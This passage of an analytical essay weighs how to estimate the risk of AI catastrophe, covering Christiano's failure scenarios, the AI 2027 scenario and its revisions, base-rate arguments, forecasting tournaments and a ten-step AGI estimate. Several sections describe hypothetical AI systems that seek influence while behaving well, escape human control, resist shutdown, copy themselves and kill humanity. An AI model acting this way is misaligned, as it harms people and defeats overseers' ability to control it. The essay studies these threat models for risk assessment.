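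Drawing the tree reveals cases that the group missed. Three reasons for harm and three reasons for not noticing the harm make nine combinations, and the group thought of only five. In one of the other four, a system pursues its own goal and would not need to be good at hiding, because staff dismiss the alarms it sets off.

The exercise can also show that a supposed condition isn't necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a harmful propensity as necessary for active loss of control, but only two of these five explanations involve one. An analyst who copied that condition into a model of undetected harm would leave out honest mistakes and misuse.

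The tree also helps in choosing defences. Restricting the system's access would make all five explanations less likely. A complete log that nobody can switch off would deal with the two explanations in which there was no record, provided someone reads it.

To get a probability, the analyst still has to estimate how likely each condition is given the earlier ones. Multiplying invented figures of 80% for access, 5% for severely harmful actions and 20% for nobody noticing in time gives 0.8%. Counting explanations can't replace these estimates. Two of the five involve a system with its own goal, but the group could have split either one in two, so we can't conclude that such systems account for 40% of the risk.

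### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is one of the best-known scenarios of AI catastrophe. Christiano argues that the stereotype of a malicious system suddenly overpowering humanity is probably wrong, and describes two alternatives.

In one scenario, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what they really want, such as less crime. Society gradually loses the ability to steer itself. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as this serves them, until so many automated systems fail together that people can't recover.

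Both stories assume that people have failed at intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. They describe what might follow such a failure, so they don't show how likely the failure is. At the time, Christiano thought people were more likely than not to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Neither story requires a war or a sudden jump in capabilities, though he thought either event would make matters worse.

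Christiano also left out details that some readers needed. One journalist took "influence" to mean social influence, as when a company wins over investors, and described a future in which people become irrelevant but AI systems never take over by force. Christiano agreed this was a misreading and said control of the military was a central example of what he had meant. But he did not think it mattered whether there was a literal robot army, because people would already be in trouble by then.

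### "AI 2027" and its revisions

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is far more specific. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as its AI systems take over coding and then AI research. In late 2027 the company finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, and a committee has to decide whether to continue. In one ending the company continues, and by mid-2030 AI systems have killed everyone to make room for solar panels and data centres. In the other it slows down, and humanity survives.

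The events before the committee's decision can't be sufficient for extinction, because they also lead to the ending in which people survive. The fatal ending requires misaligned systems that can defeat humanity's defences, and people who keep giving those systems power until it is too late. The company, the dates and the solar panels are illustrative details.

The dates have attracted the most attention. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. Despite the headline, their update gave no date for the destruction of humanity. Kokotajlo pointed out that their forecasts were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

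In April 2026, however, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has been roughly 70–90% as fast as in the story. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

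The same update rates the story's chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, as close to accurate, and the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", as mostly wrong, because China does not appear to have merged its AI projects as predicted. This suggests that the story's pace of progress does not depend on the merger, which is only an illustrative detail in that respect. The merger could still matter to the ending, because fear of a close Chinese rival gives the committee a reason to press on, but American rivals could create the same pressure.

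FutureSearch, a forecasting company, began with a more conservative forecast than the authors did. Three of the authors moved towards its position during 2025, but Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back in early 2026. The authors have also criticised their earlier method, which relied on the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They say people disagree strongly about how much this trend will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates. The AI Futures Project concedes that the story overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, which makes progress since then harder to grade.

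These criticisms mostly concern timing and don't settle whether systems that automate AI research would be misaligned, or whether they could defeat humanity. Fast progress in coding is weak evidence on either question, because many people who expect humanity to survive also predicted that progress.

### An analysis without a story

Sienicki and Sienicki describe pathways to catastrophe but don't write any of them out as a story. They consider how an AI system's capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence could make it dangerous. They say a system could be dangerous without having all of these properties, since one with little autonomy could still help a malicious user.

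The strictest requirements for a written failure scenario come from the definition of its outcome. Human extinction means that nobody is left alive, so the scenario must explain how the harm reaches survivors who live far apart and depend on different infrastructure. For irreversible collapse, it must explain why the survivors could never rebuild, not just why they had failed to by a certain date. For permanent disempowerment, it must explain why people could never regain their influence.

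These requirements can be applied to the other two accounts. The fatal ending of *AI 2027* meets the definition of extinction because the systems deliberately kill everyone. Christiano's first story could happen without anyone dying, but only if something prevents people from later changing course.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no dates or probabilities and treat the order of events as illustrative. This protects them from the errors that *AI 2027* made about China, but it also means readers can check much less against what actually happens.

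### The cost of detail

Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that detail makes a story more convincing, but every added detail makes the whole story less probable. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems automate AI research and then escape human control. A writer adds four details about the companies and countries involved, each with a 70% chance given everything before it. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.2 × 0.7⁴, or about 4.8%. If one detail turns out to be false, the full story can't come true, but the reader may still have good reason to give the central claim about a 20% chance.

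Critics who treat the mistake about China as a refutation of *AI 2027* are judging only whether the exact story is right. Supporters can also go wrong if they expect extinction because they find the plot believable, since its details aren't evidence for that ending.

A vivid story can also make people neglect other possibilities. One reader of Christiano's essay worried that people would fixate on a single story and come to see it as the main concern. The experiments with incomplete fault trees partly support this worry, since people underweighted the branches they did not see.

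Proponents of scenarios can reply that a scenario is meant to expose missing conditions and defences, and that nobody should use its plot to estimate its probability. Vague accounts make missing steps easy to overlook. "The AI escapes human control" sounds like one event, but someone writing the scene must decide what the system can reach, who is watching it and why they don't stop it. Each answer suggests something a defender could change.

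This reply is good when people analyze the story afterwards. They can remove one detail at a time and ask whether the ending could still happen, then write other stories that reach the same ending by different routes. A step that appears in only one story isn't necessary, but one that appears in all of them may be either necessary or a sign that the writers share a blind spot. A group that does this with *AI 2027* would soon drop the detail about solar panels and concentrate on how the company could tell whether its system was misaligned and who would have the authority to stop it.

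The reply fails if readers remember a date or a level of alarm but not the conditions. Writers can't fully prevent this. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a separate post to correct common misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed. Such misunderstandings would be less likely if the scenario itself stated which steps its ending requires and gave any probabilities separately for each step.

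## Base rates and the argument that nothing like this has happened

It is possible to reject a threat model without looking at any of its steps. AI has never wiped out humanity, the argument goes, and everyone who has announced the end of the world so far has been wrong. This is an argument from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. It has four parts:

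1. No such event has ever occurred.
2. Predictions of doom have usually failed.
3. The probability is therefore very low.
4. The burden of proof lies with those who warn.

The history is accurate. The conclusions about probability and the burden of proof are much harder to get from it than they look.

### What an uneventful record shows

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 study listed the missing precedents. Nobody has built AI that matches or surpasses people's general abilities. No technology has been able to kill everyone (the commenter expects that some people would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic). Weapons that can kill over a million people have never been cheap and easy to copy. No supply chain runs without people, and no hacker could take over all the world's technology at once. This list is better than a general claim that nothing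 like this has happened, because it covers each step separately and people can watch which points are becoming less true.

The standard way to estimate the probability of an event that has not yet happened comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. By Laplace's rule, an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next trial and an m/(n + m + 1) chance of happening at least once in the next m trials.

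AI research began as a field in 1956, which gives about 70 years without an AI-caused extinction. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, for next year and 74/145, or 51%, for the 74 years to 2100. Someone who instead counts the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed gets 74/300,075, or 0.025%, for the same 74 years. The first estimate for 2100 is about 2,000 times the second, although both apply the same rule to the same absence of extinctions.

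Neither figure is worth using, because the rule treats every possible annual risk as equally likely before any evidence, which amounts to a 50% chance of extinction in the first year. If we start from 1 in 1,000 instead, the chance over the next m years, after n uneventful ones, is m/(n + m + 999). For the next 74 years, that is 6.9% with no record and 6.5% after 70 uneventful years. Starting from 1 in 100,000 gives 0.07% with or without the record. A record this short barely changes the answer, so anyone who ends up with a very low probability must have started with one.

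The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year. For most of those 70 years, AI systems were far too weak to threaten anyone. Only years in which AI was capable enough to cause the catastrophe are evidence about the risk, and on most accounts there have been none.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a more careful use of the same idea. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, commissioned a report that estimated when human-level AI would arrive from little more than how long people had been trying without success and how much effort they had put in. Its best guesses, made in 2021, were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. These probabilities are for one capability step, not a catastrophe, but they show that a few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few decades.

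An extinction also leaves nobody to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, each on its own planet. On 500 safe planets, 10% of the civilisations have died out, and on 500 dangerous ones, 90% have. Half of all the civilisations are gone, yet every survivor has a history with no extinctions, so nobody can infer the true frequency directly from that record. Survival might still be evidence of living on a safe planet, since 450 of the 500 survivors do. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may reason this way, because survivors would see the same record on either kind of planet. The dispute matters more for old risks such as asteroids than for AI, because people have been exposed to AI for very few years.

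### Failed prophecies

Every prediction that humanity would die out by a certain date has failed. If one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. We would therefore see only failed predictions whether such predictions are worthless or just usually wrong.

Predictions of smaller disasters can be checked afterwards because people survive, and some prove correct. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch because cold weather had stiffened the seals in its booster rockets. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that engineers at the company that supplied the seals had warned six months earlier of a fatal failure, and had spent hours the day before the launch arguing against it. Managers overruled them. If the managers had listened, the shuttle would probably have flown safely on a warmer day, and the warning might now look like a false alarm.

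A narrower version of the argument is that enthusiasts have promised human-level AI for decades. Karnofsky cites a historical review that found one period of such optimism, from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts expected human-level AI soon, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. The optimists were also predicting that AI would be capable, not that it would be dangerous.

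The sceptics are right, as Karnofsky accepts, that most people who have claimed their cause could decide the fate of the world must have been mistaken. That is a good reason to start with a low probability and ask for a mechanism that others can check. How far the probability should rise after the check is a separate question.

### Rival reference classes

Estimating a base rate requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that count as comparable. At least three reference classes are in use for AI.

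| Reference class | What happened | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Many thousands of inventions, no human extinctions | Almost none could make plans or resist a shutdown |
| Prophecies of doom | None has come true | Nobody could have recorded a success |
| Species that met a more capable one | Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived | Mammoths did not design humans, and many smaller species did well |

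Each reference class can also be drawn more narrowly or more widely. The species comparison looks grim if the class is large mammals, but much less so if it is all animals, since rats and pigeons have prospered alongside people. New technologies look safe as a whole, but very few of them can act on their own plans, and those few have a very short history.

One response is to give some weight to several reference classes. To take invented numbers, suppose someone thinks the record of new technologies suggests a 0.01% risk and the record of displaced species suggests 30%. If they put 90% of the weight on technologies and 10% on species, the total is 3%. To get the total down to 0.1%, they would have to put only about 0.3% of the weight on species. So to dismiss the risk confidently, a sceptic has to be almost certain that the comparison with species is irrelevant, as well as believing that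 the comparison with technologies is good.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

A sceptic can also refuse to give a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and that none works for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk from past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing those cases, the reference class, always takes some judgement, and that AI differs from other forecasting problems in degree. Two reasonable sets of past drivers might give accident risks that differ by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but forecasters could still compare it with other countries that left international agreements.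 For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The forecaster can instead use a theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

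That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts, scored logarithmically, to show reliably that this forecaster is worse.

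The figure is so high because of the questions they chose. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and those average 0.5%, so the cautious forecaster is rarely wrong and never by much. A test of one-in-a-million events would expose the same forecaster after about 300 questions, because if each event had a 1% chance, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would still take about 30,000 questions. I think the more serious problem is that skill with other rare events might not carry over to AI.

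Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules penalize a forecaster far more for calling a real risk impossible than for exaggerating a tiny one, so an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the range. This last argument is weaker, because someone torn evenly between 0.01% and 2% should say about 1%. That average is their probability, just as the ordinary average was the right summary of Bates's simulations.

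Their conclusion is limited to public policy. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it with more than somebody's guess. A commenter on their essay raised a difficulty that they had not. The risk from an asteroid can be measured against a clear baseline in which nobody tries to deflect it, but the risk from AI has no such baseline, because developers work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product that sells.

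Another commenter replied that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, and it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the risk is high.

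*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, since others can track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful. The two sides still disagree about whether a good record on milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophe, and the tournament results below are relevant to that question.

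### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions are costly and their supporters justify them with high estimates of the risk. Price places it on those who dismiss the risk. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be to be safely ignored. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

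These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a burden of proof is a rule for deciding what to do, not a way of estimating a probability. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should acquit, but acquitting doesn't change that probability. Similarly, someone might think a 1% risk justifies making AI companies report accidents but not banning their research. "The burden of proof is on you" can therefore be a fair answer to a demand for a ban without being a reason to believe that the risk is 0.01%.

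Price suggests using commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to acceptable risk. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which is 12,000 times higher. The risk of a single flight isn't directly comparable to the risk from decades of AI development, but the gap is wide enough to remain after a lot of adjustment.

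One objection is that anyone could then stop any project by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that this doesn't apply to AI, since the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. Price would trust the experts who are warning, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those probabilities baseless and want to see what supports them.

### An outside view on every step

Some people use base rates inside a decomposition, as Bentham's Bulldog did by taking "the outside view" on each step of the argument for doom. Harms replied that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of a hundred years implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century. Someone asked about the chance of surviving 2093, for example, might answer 99% because they have no better estimate.

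No single answer looks alarmist. But if the same person had divided the century into months and given each a 99% chance of passing without disaster, disaster would have been almost certain. The result depends on the size of the steps. In the reviewer's list, disaster needs every step, so the same habit of giving each step a similar probability, whatever its size, makes disaster look unlikely.

Harms's explanation is that someone who splits the future into stages has already taken an inside view, one that depends on the details of the case. The question about 2093 concerns a world that has lived with superintelligence for 67 years, and we have no record of such worlds. Using 99% for 2093 also leaves out what we would have learned in those 67 years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the annual risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 9.1%. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example.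 If humanity survives to 2093, the annual risk is almost certainly the lower one, so the risk for that year is about 0.1%. The chance of disaster over the century is 19%, compared with 63% if the risk were 1% every year.

Individual steps can still have base rates. Rasmussen's team used good records of how often pumps and valves fail. A step such as "a company releases a product with a known fault" also has plenty of precedents. It is a mistake to give a step a round number with no record to support it and call that an outside view.

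### The 2022 tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Participants explained their forecasts and earned money for persuading others. The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts also disagreed with each other, with a quarter of them putting the chance of extinction at 0.25% or less and another quarter at 12% or more.

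Hardly any participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

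Critics offered a simpler explanation, that the debate had been shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments for AI extinction before, and thought that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped. He said he had spent so long on the forum LessWrong that it was easy to forget that smart people thought otherwise.

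### The adversarial collaboration

The institute designed its 2023 study partly to test this complaint. The 22 participants spent eight weeks on AI alone, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics read the main arguments for worrying, and most questioned AI risk experts in seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

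| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Those three were responding to events outside the study rather than to the other group's arguments. By the end, both groups could summarise each other's views well, which is moderate evidence that their disagreement was not just a misunderstanding.

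The study can't show that the arguments would fail to persuade an open-minded forecaster, because the organisers chose sceptics who had already put extinction below 1% in the tournament and concerned participants they expected to put it above 10%. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that an argument that fails to move smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough to overcome a general rule that long, complicated arguments about the future are wrong. This point would be stronger if the organisers had picked those people at random.

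The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers suggested about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

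Very fast economic growth was a crux of the opposite kind, because learning whether it happens would tend to push the two sides further apart. For the concerned group, it was also more informative than any crux due to be settled by 2030. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The 22 participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no change. Some took it as a sign that AI was powerful, others as a sign that people had it under control.

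Both groups expected very powerful AI by 2100, so the gap comes mainly from their disagreement about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics and delays before businesses adopt new technology. They also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that lead them to kill everyone, and they expected society to respond better to danger.

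The estimates for different kinds of extinction by 2100 show where the groups are furthest apart.

| How AI causes extinction | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI does it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People misuse AI | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

The groups are closest on misuse by people, which has many precedents. The definition of the outcome also matters. In this study an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A takeover that left most people alive and comfortable would not count, but it would under Carlsmith's definition. A looser definition removes only part of the disagreement. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' medians were 1% and 32%.

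The groups nearly agreed about the risk over a thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The sceptics spread this risk over the centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100. Several sceptics described even their low estimates for this century as worryingly high, and one called 1% a high risk.

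Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to the groups' starting points, which were two of the reference classes above. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Evidence could still shift these starting points, as when one concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often animals had actually died out after humans appeared.

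### How the forecasters have done since

The tournament also asked short-range questions, and the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known by 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, everyone had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it most. These are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
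|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast AI improved in general, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence in the experts' favour than any one of them alone. Multiplying the four ratios to get a factor of about 65 would repeat the mistake of treating linked events as independent.

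The groups did about equally well across all the questions, because many of the questions weren't about AI. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The typical forecaster also did no better than a simple rule of assuming that nothing would change. This supports the sceptics' starting point for most subjects, though the AI results show that the same rule can do badly when a field is moving fast.

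More recent forecasts have had the same problem. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found in October that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

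Some forecasts were close, and some predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close, including 40% for a difficult mathematics test on which the best result was 40.7%. The exception was a test of hacking skill, for which the forecast was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

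### Why the errors say more about capability than catastrophe

The sceptics' large errors about AI progress don't directly show that they are wrong about extinction too. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already thought very powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, so making it certain would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

The other steps concern what goals AI systems would have, whether people could stop them and whether anyone would survive. No benchmark measures these, and the AI results that the forecasters got wrong did not concern them. In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risk. This removes the argument that superforecasters deserve trust on extinction because they forecast better. Narayanan and Kapoor had said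 that if people use any of the tournament's estimates, they should prefer the superforecasters', but the experts did just as well on the short-range questions.

Still, speed can affect the later steps. Many of the sceptics' reasons for expecting survival were reasons for expecting delay, such as slow robotics, slow adoption and warning signs long before the danger. If developments they expected in the 2200s arrive in the 2050s, part of the risk they placed in later centuries belongs in this one, and society has less time to respond. A sceptic surprised by AI progress should therefore re-estimate the later steps assuming the faster pace, as well as raising the probability that powerful AI arrives.

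The evidence on delay is mixed so far. Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, but were right that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now. That gives some support to the sceptics' view that AI's effects on the world lag well behind progress in the laboratory. It is weak evidence about a system that is trying to gain power, because such a system would not have to wait for businesses to adopt it.

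Better forecasters may not help much with these steps. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their performance declines as questions become more unusual. Every later step of a decomposition is a conditional forecast, which is one of these unusual kinds of question.

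## Checking a decomposition as its conditions are met or stay missing

Analysts can check a list of conditions for a catastrophe before it happens. Some conditions are met years before the catastrophe could happen, while others stay missing, and both results are evidence about the remaining probabilities. An estimate from 2023 is a good test because it gave a probability for each of ten steps, and more than three years have passed.

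In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got a 0.4% chance. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance between about 10% and 45%. Neither author was dismissive of AI, as Sanders worked at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK.

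### Ten steps to transformative AGI

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" defines transformative AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable work, at about the cost of a human or less, with a limit of $25 an hour. It also requires companies to have deployed such systems at scale by 2043. Superhuman AI that costs too much would not count, nor would cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities or self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job.

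| Step | Chance given the earlier steps | Running total | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | Nobody knows how yet |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% | Many skills take people years of practice |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% | Chips are far less efficient than brains |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades |
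| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | AGI might need a billion silicon wafers |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% | Governments will probably act |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | An advanced system might advise slowing down |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% | An invasion of Taiwan could stop most AI chip production |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% | Engineered pandemics become easier |
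| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% | One every 200 years, with a 50% chance of a long enough delay |

The five technical steps alone bring the total down to about 1%, and the cost step lowers it the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guess that AGI needs about as much computing as a human brain, and are 80% sure the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 of that. They estimate that 2023 chips were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expect chips to improve by a factor of at most about 100. That leaves a gap of a factor of 1,000, so AGI would have to run on a thousandth of a brain's computing. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of this is about 17%, close to the 16% they give.

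They concede that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defend theirs against two of the charges in the multiple-stage fallacy. They say they did not overlook other routes, because the steps are generic and don't assume any particular kind of algorithm. Their one strong assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They also say they conditioned properly. In a world on its way to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war.

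This is more careful than Silver's six coin tosses, since some of the adjustments raise the total and others lower it. It is harder to say whether they are large enough. For example, the cost and chip steps both depend on how much computing AGI needs. If AGI turns out to be cheap to run, it probably needs fewer chips too, so the chip step should become considerably more likely once the cost step is met.

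Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers and predict that most readers' totals will struggle to get above 10%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would have to average 79%, whereas theirs average 58%. But this test is only useful if the steps are the right ones, and critics object that the path requires more conditions to hold together than necessary. Suppose a project succeeds if the combined score of five independent teams is above average. Requiring every team to be above average gives the project a 1 in 32 chance, but its true chance is 1 in 2 because a strong team can make up for a weak one. Similarly, very good algorithms could make up for slow learning or scarce chips. AI that automates research could also come first and then help people design the robots.

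Conditional probabilities can allow for this, and the cost step lets better software compensate for worse chips. The objection is strongest for the learning step. Humans take years to learn a trade, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a system at once and pool what they learn. The reply is that many skills need real-world feedback, which is slow and expensive to get. A company can simulate billions of miles of driving, but it still has to send out cars to learn where the simulation is wrong.

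### What has moved since 2023

The algorithms have improved fastest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) tracks a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's largely software tasks, the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

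Progress is weaker where the work requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. The learning step therefore looks much more likely than 40% for checkable work, but it is still unclear whether models can learn the slow, real-world skills that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about.

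What programmers pay for AI agents gives some indirect evidence about cost. Taken at face value, the paper's central figures imply that an hour of human-level work on 2023 chips would cost 100,000 times $25, or $2.5 million. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that by 2025 ordinary programmers were using agents that could automate hours-long software tasks. Those programmers were not paying millions of dollars an hour, so for programming, at least, the computing required must be far below the paper's central guess.

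The step isn't met, because it covers nearly all human work. Still, an analyst could reasonably lower the central guess for AGI by a factor of 100. On the same bell curve, that would raise the 16% to about 37%. The effect on the total depends on what else the analyst accepts.

| Change to the estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms and fast learning are certain | 1.7% |
| The same, and the cost step rises to 37% | 3.9% |
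| All three steps are certain | 10.4% |

Robots and chips are the main technical obstacles left, though one kind of robot, the driverless taxi, has done well. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, reports that by June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo took more than a decade to open that service, starting in Phoenix suburbs with new roads and sunny weather. Its record shows that a hard physical task can be automated, but doesn't suggest that a general-purpose robot will follow quickly.

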